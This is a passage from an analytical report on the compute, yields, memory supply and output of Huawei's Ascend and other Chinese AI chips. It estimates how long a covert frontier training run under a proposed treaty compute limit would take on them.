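An estimate of a run's length has to count operations the same way for training compute and utilization. If the compute comes from the six-times rule, the utilization for Pangu Ultra MoE should be 14% to 20%. Using 30% instead would make the run look up to twice as fast as it was.

Chip time per token avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations. Pangu Ultra MoE needed 4.1 milliseconds of chip time per token. The dense Pangu Ultra needed between 3.9 and 5.6 milliseconds, although it does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. The two models score about the same on reasoning tests (for example, 81.3% and 80.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition). On Ascend chips in 2025, a mixture-of-experts design therefore saved at most about a quarter of the chip time.

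DeepSeek-V3 is almost the same size as Pangu Ultra MoE, so its training can be used to compare Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 0.65 milliseconds of chip time per token. After a small correction for model size, one H800 did the work of six of Huawei's chips. An H800's rated 16-bit speed is only 2.5 to 3.5 times that of a 910B, so FP8 training and better utilization must account for the remaining factor of 1.7 to 2.4.

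### LongCat-2.0

The largest training run reported on Chinese chips produced LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares it in size with DeepSeek's latest flagship. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. The *LongCat-2.0* model card describes pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens without needing to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. By the six-times rule, this took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

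Meituan said it used 50,000 domestic chips to train its new AI model but did not name the chipmaker, according to The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. 凤凰网 reports that they were Ascends. The model is often said to have run on 910Cs, but xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, cautions that this is an inference. A detail in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, supports this inference. The summary describes groups of up to 48 fully connected machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 48 machines.

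The cluster that trained Meituan's LongCat-2.0 processed more than a trillion tokens a day in steady operation, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which agrees with reports that pre-training lasted just over a month. That rate works out to 67 TFLOPS for each of the 50,000 chips.

The utilization estimate depends on whether Meituan counted whole 910Cs or dies as chips. If it counted whole 910Cs, they delivered 9% of their rated speed. If it counted dies, as Huawei often does, they delivered 17%. Dies seem more likely because they fit better with the results for Pangu Ultra MoE. xyzlabs gives an MFU of over 30%, which is 1.8 times the six-times-rule figure for dies and 3.5 times the figure for whole chips. For Pangu Ultra MoE, the same ratio was between 1.5 and 2.1.

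Meituan began preparing for the run in 2023, when it started working with domestic chips. It wrote its own kernels for attention, expert layers and other parts of the model, automated recovery from faults, and added checks for bits that flip during a calculation. Meituan says these efforts cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) 1.5-fold. The failure rate matters especially for Chinese chips because, according to Epoch AI, the domestic supply is high in defects.

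### What "trained on domestic chips" covers

Pre-training, post-training and inference can each run on different hardware. Pre-training builds a model from scratch and uses most of the compute. Post-training adapts it to particular tasks, often with far less data, and inference runs the finished model. Headlines about Chinese chips don't always distinguish between these stages.

| Model | Chips | Parameters (active) | Reported MFU | Stages on domestic chips |
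|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion (all) | over 52% | pre-training and post-training |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion (39 billion) | 30.0% | pre-training and post-training |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 50,000, probably Ascend dies | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 30% | all three |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen version | at least 1,000 Ascend 910C | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 34.2% | post-training |
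| RoboBrain 2.5 | about 1,000 Moore Threads S5000 | 8 billion | not given | pre-training and post-training |

In the Shenzhen run, the team took DeepSeek's finished model and specialised it in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* puts the cluster at 1,000 or more 910Cs. The work shows that 910Cs can process a model of this size at a respectable speed, but not that they can sustain that speed through months of pre-training.

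Smaller training runs on Chinese chips began earlier. Epoch AI names iFlytek's Spark 3.5, from January 2024, as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. In January 2026 the developer Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image model trained entirely on Ascend chips, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that Baidu trained its Ernie 5.1 model on its own Kunlun chips, after starting up a cluster of 34,000 of them in 2025. Cambricon's chips have been used mainly for inference and some smaller industry models. No utilization figures have been published for any of these runs, so Huawei's chips are the only Chinese ones for which a utilization range has much support.

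These runs were exceptions, at least until 2025. Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western hardware. Developers who could get Nvidia chips preferred them for training and used Huawei's for inference, but a covert project might have to train on Chinese chips.

### DeepSeek and Ascend

The best-known evidence against Ascend is a failed run at DeepSeek, which struggled to train its planned R2 model on the chips, according to press reports in August 2025. The news site Mugglehead summarises the reported causes as unstable performance, slow communication between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

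The account rests on unnamed sources and gives no chip count or utilization, so it can't provide a number for the time formula. The causes it gives are plausible because they match the losses that the Shenzhen institute later measured. Huawei had published its success with Pangu Ultra only months before the failure, so it could train on its own chips at a time when even one of China's most capable developers reportedly could not.

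It is unclear from DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, whether that has changed. Mugglehead describes the model, released in April 2026, as the company's first designed around Ascend hardware from the start. But TechRadar reports that it used Chinese chips only for inference, and 凤凰网 cites press reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. LongCat-2.0 is better evidence of progress, because the pre-training was completed by a customer of the chipmaker rather than the chipmaker itself. The two cases suggest that a first attempt at a covert run on Ascend could fail outright, while a team with several years of experience could expect to finish.

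### The "60% of an H100" figure

DeepSeek's inference tests put the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, but articles often repeat the figure as if it applied to training. When a trained model generates text one token at a time, memory bandwidth usually limits its speed, and the 910C has 96% of the H100's bandwidth. Training depends more on arithmetic speed, on the links between thousands of chips and on weeks of stable operation.

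Epoch AI applies the 60% to the H100's rated speed of 989 TFLOPS and gets 593 TFLOPS, about 80% of the 910C's rated speed. But H100s are slower than their rating in practice, reaching 700 to 750 TFLOPS on large matrix multiplications in SemiAnalysis trials that Epoch AI itself cites. Sixty percent of that would be 420 to 450 TFLOPS, less than 60% of the 910C's rated speed. Even 420 is about three times the 133 TFLOPS that each 910C seems to have delivered in the LongCat-2.0 run.

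### Linking more chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips partly by connecting more of them at high speed. In the cluster that trained Pangu Ultra, only the eight chips in each server had fast links to each other. Between servers, each chip could transfer 25 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 50 in total. CloudMatrix 384 connects all 384 of its chips through one network, called Unified Bus, at a total of 784 gigabytes per second per chip, about 16 times as fast.

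NVLink, Nvidia's equivalent, provides 900 gigabytes per second to an H100 and 1,800 to a B200. Huawei's links are close in speed to the H100's but less than half as fast as the B200's. However, they join 384 chips, while NVLink typically joins eight in a server or 72 in a rack. Together, the 384 chips have nearly twice the rated 16-bit speed of 72 B200s.

The faster network has reduced only some of the losses. According to Tabbit, Meituan's large groups of connected machines raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. In the Shenzhen run, sending tokens to their experts took under 8% of total time, although this traffic is often a serious bottleneck for mixture-of-experts models. Before tuning, the chips still spent more than half their time on communication, because the fast links couldn't remove the delays from uneven pipeline stages or splitting layers among chips with little memory.

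The Atlas 950 SuperPoD extends the same design to 8,192 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei plans to house them in 160 cabinets covering about 1,000 square meters and to give each chip a link speed of 2,000 gigabytes per second, which is 2.5 times that of CloudMatrix and slightly above the B200's. Larger memory on each chip would also reduce the need to split layers across chips. These benefits are still projections, because all the training measurements described here come from the older 910 chips or from runs that probably used them.

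### A range for Ascend and for Nvidia

For dense models, Nvidia's results look similar to Huawei's. Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 48% to 52% for mid-sized models in a family of small Romanian language models, trained on just four H100s. The average for the whole family works out at 45% because the smallest and largest models did worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%. A range of 40% to 50% fits both companies' chips, though the evidence for Ascend comes only from Pangu Ultra.

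For mixture-of-experts models, the six-times rule gives 14% to 20% of rated speed for Pangu Ultra MoE and, if Meituan counted dies, 17% for LongCat-2.0. The figures for Nvidia chips on the same basis are higher but vary more. DeepSeek-V3's chip time implies 343 TFLOPS per H800, or 35% of its rated 16-bit speed. The Beam run reached 21% on B300s, which is much closer to the Ascend results. Faster chips are harder to keep busy. The B300's rated speed is 2.3 times the H800's, but each B300 in the Beam run did only 1.4 times as much useful arithmetic per second as an H800 did for DeepSeek.

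| Model type | Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia H100 to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 15–20% | 20–35% |

These percentages are shares of rated 16-bit speed, with training compute calculated by the six-times rule. For a mixture-of-experts model, the midpoints multiply Nvidia's advantage in rated speed by about 1.6. DeepSeek-V3's 35% already includes the benefit of FP8, so it belongs with the 16-bit speed ratios. Combining it with the H100's FP8 speed would count that benefit twice. The same run reached 17% of rated FP8 speed.

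A reasonable estimate is that the 950DT would deliver 8% to 17% of its rated FP8 speed in training. The low end assumes that it matches the worst 910 results in 16 bits and gains nothing from FP8. The high end assumes that it reaches the same share of its rated speed as DeepSeek's H800s. An inexperienced team could fall below any of these ranges, since the Shenzhen institute got barely a third of its final speed when it used the public recipe.

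## Yield, memory supply and the number of domestic chips made

Huawei probably made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and is on course for 1.1 to 1.5 million in 2026. Even 1.5 million would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output. A single covert run needs far fewer chips. Meituan reported using 50,000 for LongCat-2.0, which is about 3% of 1.5 million. But a memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can finish, and many of those it has made contain Taiwanese dies or Korean memory that it can no longer buy legally.

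### From wafer to package

Chips are made on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. The factory builds many copies of the same circuit, called dies, on each wafer, layer by layer, using light to print each pattern. It then tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and discards the dies that failed. A packaging plant mounts the good dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin base with dense wiring that connects them. A 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM.

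Yield is the share of dies or packages that work. Testing dies before packaging matters because each 910C needs two working dies. If 20% of dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing, only 4% of the pairs would have two working dies.

Packaging also causes losses. About 75% of 910Cs survived it in early 2025, according to industry sources quoted in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A failed package can waste two working dies and eight stacks of scarce memory.

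### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

Defects, such as dust particles or badly printed lines, fall on a wafer more or less at random. A larger die is more likely to contain one. If a single defect ruins a die, the expected yield is

**yield = e^(−die area × defect density)**

where *e* is about 2.718 and the defect density is the average number of defects per unit of area. Multiplying the two gives the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

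The table compares the dies of the 910C and the Ascend 950 at 0.24 defects per square centimeter, the density that reproduces the 20% yield CSIS reports for the larger 910C die. CSIS estimates that 80 of the 910C dies fit on a wafer. By the same geometry, about 143 of the smaller Ascend 950 dies would fit.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Average defects per die | 1.6 | 0.96 |
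| Yield | 20% | 38% |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies per wafer | 16 | 55 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 8 | 27 |
| Combined BF16 speed of those chips | 6,200 TFLOPS | 14,800 TFLOPS |

Each 950 is slower in BF16 than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides 2.4 times as much 16-bit computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. Most of this gain comes from yield, since the 950's advantage would be about 25% on a wafer without defects. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise describes combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

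Shrinking the die helps less when the manufacturing process is better. If SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's dies, could already get a 40% yield from the larger die, the smaller one would yield 58%. A wafer would then hold 2.6 times as many working dies of the smaller size as of the larger, instead of 3.4 times as many.

Huawei can sell a larger share of its dies than the formula implies, because some defects disable only one core. It can switch that core off and sell the die in a slower version of the chip, as it does with the 910B and the 950.

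### Yields at SMIC

A chip's manufacturing process determines how small and closely packed its transistors can be. SMIC makes 910B dies on its 7-nanometer-class N+2 process. The 910C uses the same dies, made either by SMIC or by TSMC, which also used a 7-nanometer process. The 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which Epoch AI puts at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

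Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. According to CSIS, SMIC has also lacked enough inspection and measuring tools to find and fix the causes of defects.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
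| CSIS, early 2025 | 910B dies, N+2 | about 20% | unnamed source |
| Financial Times, February 2025 | SMIC's AI chips | about 40% | two unnamed people |
| CSIS, early 2025 | SMIC's phone processors | 50–70% | no source given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei phone processor, 137 mm² | 70% | assumption |
| CSIS, early 2025 | packaging of the 910C | about 75% | industry sources |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | packaging of Ascend chips | 80% | assumption |

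None of these figures is a published measurement. The 20% and 40% figures come from people who may have seen production data, while Epoch AI chose its figures for use in calculations. CSIS's sources dispute the 40% figure, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced speed. If so, both figures could be right, with 20% of dies free of harmful defects and 40% usable.

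The formula allows a rough check of CSIS's yield figures. A 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter, close to the 0.24 implied by a 20% yield on the Ascend die. A 50% yield on the same processor would imply 0.51, which would leave only about 3% of Ascend dies free of defects. CSIS's Ascend figure therefore fits the top of its range for phone chips, 70%, much better than the bottom, 50%.

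TSMC did better on its own 7-nanometer process. CSIS reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to that process in 2020. Nvidia's A100 die, at 826 mm², is larger than Huawei's, so this yield implies only 0.11 defects per square centimeter. At that density, about half of the 910C's dies would work.

All the yield estimates for SMIC's AI chips predate volume production on N+3, so the yield of the 950's dies is unknown. A newer process often starts with more defects. But the 950's die is smaller, so its yield would still be 20% even if N+3 had two-thirds more defects per unit of area than N+2.

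### The dies from TSMC

US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but it later obtained dies through intermediaries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through Sophgo in 2024. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 2.9 million.

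This stock could account for nearly all the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Each 910B has one die and each 910C has two, so these chips contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies to make them.

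That calculation makes the sales figures for those years weak evidence of what SMIC can do. It doesn't rule out that SMIC made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues believe it made many. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), goes further and suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

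Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. A US rule from January 2025 makes it much harder to obtain more, because it allows only approved companies to order advanced chips from foreign factories. Huawei's clusters may also depend on TSMC for other parts. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's data center processors and the switches that link the chips in CloudMatrix 384.

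SMIC should have enough capacity to replace the dies. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected it to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or below in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's output that year includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At a 38% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, these chips would take about 49,000 wafers for the whole year, or 4,100 a month, which is 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity.

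The increase in capacity came partly from equipment other companies had stockpiled. CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7-nanometer output at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a target of 50,000 by the end of the year. To reach that target, SMIC took over American-made tools from the chip companies SiEn and Pensun and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. CSIS calculates that 50,000 wafers a month could provide enough working dies for 400,000 910Cs a month, before packaging losses.

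Ascend chips compete for those wafers with phone processors and other companies' AI chips. An analyst quoted in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) said SMIC's factories were running close to full in the third quarter of 2026. But Huawei is SMIC's most important customer, and a government that wanted more AI chips could have SMIC make fewer phone processors.

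### Why memory limits output

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory. The manufacturer thins dies of DRAM, the working memory used in computers, and stacks eight or more of them. It also has to make thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. Small losses add up across the layers, so if each of eight layers had a 95% chance of bonding correctly, only 66% of the stacks would work.

Before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies bought as much of it as they could. CSIS notes that news of the plan had leaked in August, leaving four months to stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

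At eight stacks per chip, 13 million are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.2 million if a quarter of the packages fail. Epoch AI's accounting shows how quickly Huawei used its part of the stockpile:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for packaging losses, they used about 7.6 million.
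- The remaining 2.8 million could supply 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs for 2026 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. This addition is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derived it from unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and calls it highly speculative. Patel and colleagues earlier alleged that the two companies sent HBM to China inside chips that didn't work. They believed this trade had stopped by September 2025, although other routes might remain.

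Huawei has reduced how much HBM its chips need. The Ascend 950DT uses four stacks instead of eight, although they must be newer and faster. The 950PR probably uses no true HBM. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. Its bandwidth is half that of the 910C's memory, and in a purported photograph of the chip it sits too far from the dies to be HBM.

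Prices suggest that HBM has become scarce. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months. A 950PR cost just over 80,000 yuan. The two chips use the same die, so most of the threefold difference probably comes from the memory, though strong demand for the 950DT could also contribute. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the price paid elsewhere.

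China's negotiators have also treated memory as the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to advanced lithography machines.

### CXMT and Chinese HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM manufacturer and best prospect for making HBM. It has plenty of factory space but has used little of it for HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT assigned about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month (2%) to HBM at the end of 2025. It expected this to rise to about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026.

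CXMT has had little commercial reason to move into HBM faster. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable than HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, and ordinary products brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier. CXMT would give up some profit by switching to HBM, so a rapid change would probably require government pressure.

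Technical problems have caused delays too. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, the generation of memory Nvidia used in the H100, to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. By January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese equipment had delayed mass production. The final assembly steps could limit supply even with enough DRAM dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

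CXMT has since begun trial production of the next version, HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, from September 2026, reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing it and could use it in products in 2027. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that Huawei and CXMT will present research on advanced memory at a conference in February 2027. Neither development adds much to the 2026 supply.

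No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Yet Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM and hasn't said who makes it. Possible sources include early production at CXMT, the smaller Chinese manufacturer XMC, and foreign memory under a Huawei label.

This uncertainty affects Epoch AI's estimate, which includes 240,000 950DTs with memory from CXMT and XMC. Epoch AI had already allowed for delay by assuming that CXMT would reach each year's HBM capacity only at the end of that year, and by adding five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. If Downing is right, even the reduced figure may be too high.

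### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Those for 2026 differ even more.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | none |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | none |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
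| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 covers all Chinese AI chips and now looks much too low. The market research firm IDC found that Huawei alone shipped more than 300,000 data-center AI chips in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The department may have counted only chips with dies made in China, excluding those with TSMC dies, and IDC may have included smaller Ascend chips that other estimates leave out. Patel and colleagues had already called the department's figure very inaccurate.

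According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm published an estimate of 805,000 that September. The lower estimate resembles SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, when it expected the foreign memory to be gone. McGuire's own figures are scenarios for testing whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia. The median case follows the highest public estimates that McGuire accepted for 2025, and the high case doubles the median.

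For 2026, the large difference between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI comes mostly from what each counts. They nearly agree about chips with Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI then adds chips that SemiAnalysis left out or didn't expect:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
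|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory such as LPDDR but thought it unsuitable for advanced language models. Huawei nevertheless used such memory in the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 for the 950PR from press reports of Huawei's plans. Its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but the two totals probably aren't independent evidence, since both depend on what Huawei intended to make.

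IDC's data provide a better check. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode. At that rate, it would ship 1.14 million over the full year, above McGuire's median case. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, because Huawei planned to start selling the 950DT in the fourth quarter, but the memory shortage makes it uncertain.

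The first-half shipments also suggest that SMIC can make dies for the 950 in quantity. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had memory for only 430,000 910Cs in all of 2026. At least 140,000 of the 572,000 chips shipped must therefore have been 950PRs, unless Huawei was also selling older, smaller models or chips left over from 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, with 3.8% of the computing power. Epoch AI's uncertainty range extends only to 6%, so the conclusion that Huawei is far behind doesn't depend on the exact number of Ascends.

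The 880,000 H100e figure overstates the chips' training performance because it doesn't account for the 910C's lack of FP8. Compared with H100s training in FP8, the 430,000 910Cs would count as about 170,000 H100e instead of 340,000, and the total would fall to about 710,000. More than half of that would come from 950PRs.

About 43% of the 880,000 H100e depends on foreign HBM. Without the stockpile and smuggling, Huawei would have about 500,000 H100e, and only 120,000 of those would come from chips with HBM. A state that wanted a training cluster without foreign memory would therefore have to choose between scarce 950DTs and 950PRs with slower memory.

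Large customers already compete for the 950DT. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A covert project that took 20,000 would use 6% of that supply, and other buyers would notice if their deliveries were late.

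### Other Chinese chipmakers

Other Chinese companies together probably ship at least two-thirds as many AI chips as Huawei. TechNode gives IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026, which imply a total of about 2 million chips, including Nvidia's. The figures below for companies other than Nvidia and Huawei are approximate because they are calculated from rounded shares.

| Company | Share of shipments in China | Units, first half of 2026 |
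|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The last row covers smaller Chinese suppliers and any remaining foreign ones. Iluvatar CoreX, one of the Chinese suppliers, doubled the number of chips it plans to ship to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2026 to 100,000, according to a Reuters source. Zhang notes that MetaX and Moore Threads each reported revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026. For Moore Threads, that was almost 19 times as much as a year earlier. These revenue figures don't show how many training chips the companies sold.

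Zhang also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that shipments of high-end AI chips in China will reach 5 million in 2026. That figure very likely includes foreign chips as well as Chinese ones, because IDC counted only 2 million AI chips of all makes in the first half, and a third of them were Nvidia's.

Unit counts overstate the smaller companies' importance for training. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. If Huawei's output in 2026 is 880,000 H100e, the other companies would add about 220,000, for a national total of 1.1 million. These companies also need many of the same scarce inputs as Huawei. Cambricon uses SMIC's factories and, Reuters reports, has raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% because of the cost of HBM. A state could add these companies' chips to a hidden stockpile, but the memory shortage would still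 limit the stockpile's size.

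## How many more chips and days a training run would need

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five months on 20,000 H100s and about eight on 20,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would take only 20 days longer on 1,000 910Cs than on 1,000 H100s, and a state could make up the difference by adding 700 more 910Cs. For a run as large as the biggest one known, a state would need about 70,000 more 910Cs than H100s to finish in five months.

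### The calculation for 10²⁶ FLOP

The time formula divides training compute by the number of useful operations the cluster does in a day. For 20,000 910Cs at 30% utilization, the steps are:

1. Each chip has a rated speed of 781 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 30% it does 234 trillion useful ones.
2. Together, 20,000 chips do 4.69 × 10¹⁸ per second.
3. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that makes 4.05 × 10²³.
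4. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4.05 × 10²³ gives 247 days.

The table gives the same calculation for other chips. The last column shows how many of each chip it would take to finish in 146 days, the time the H100s need in 16 bits.

| Chip and format | Rated speed (TFLOPS) | Utilization | Days on 20,000 chips | Chips for 146 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 40% | 146 | 20,000 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 35% | 84 | 11,400 |
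| B300, FP8 | 4,500 | 35% | 37 | 5,000 |
| Ascend 910B (fastest version), BF16 | 400 | 30% | 482 | 66,000 |
| Ascend 910C, BF16 | 781 | 30% | 247 | 34,000 |
| Ascend 950DT (36 cores), FP8 | 1,034 | 30% | 187 | 25,500 |

With the slower 950DTs that Huawei lists for the Atlas 950, the run would take 210 days instead of 187.

The utilization figures are round assumptions. The 40% for the H100 is the low end of the range for dense models. The 30% for Ascend chips lies between their results with dense models (40–50%) and with mixture-of-experts models (15–20%). The 35% for FP8 is roughly what a chip would reach if it ran at 40% in 16 bits and then switched nine-tenths of the work to FP8.

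Estimates scaled up from real training runs depend heavily on the type of model. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model, on 8,192 Ascends, probably 910Bs. At the same efficiency, 20,000 of them would do 10²⁶ FLOP in 280 to 400 days, depending on the chip version, which is faster than the table implies. Scaling up from Meituan's LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model, gives a longer time than the table implies. If its 50,000 chips were dies, they amounted to 25,000 910Cs, which did about 10²⁵ FLOP in 35 days. At that rate, 20,000 910Cs would need about 440 days for 10²⁶ FLOP.

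The next table therefore separates the two types of model, using the measured utilization ranges and each chip's 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Dense model, days on 20,000 chips | Mixture-of-experts model, days on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 117–146 | 167–293 |
| B300 | 51–64 | 73–129 |
| Ascend 910C | 148–185 | 370–494 |

At the midpoints of these utilization ranges, a 910C cluster takes 1.3 times as long as an H100 cluster to train a dense model and twice as long to train a mixture-of-experts model. The 950DT is expected to reach only 8–17% of its rated FP8 speed when training mixture-of-experts models. At that speed the run would take 330 to 700 days, so the 187 days in the first table are realistic only for a dense model.

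A state might still choose a mixture-of-experts model, since it needs fewer operations to reach a given level of ability.

### A run at the proposed limit

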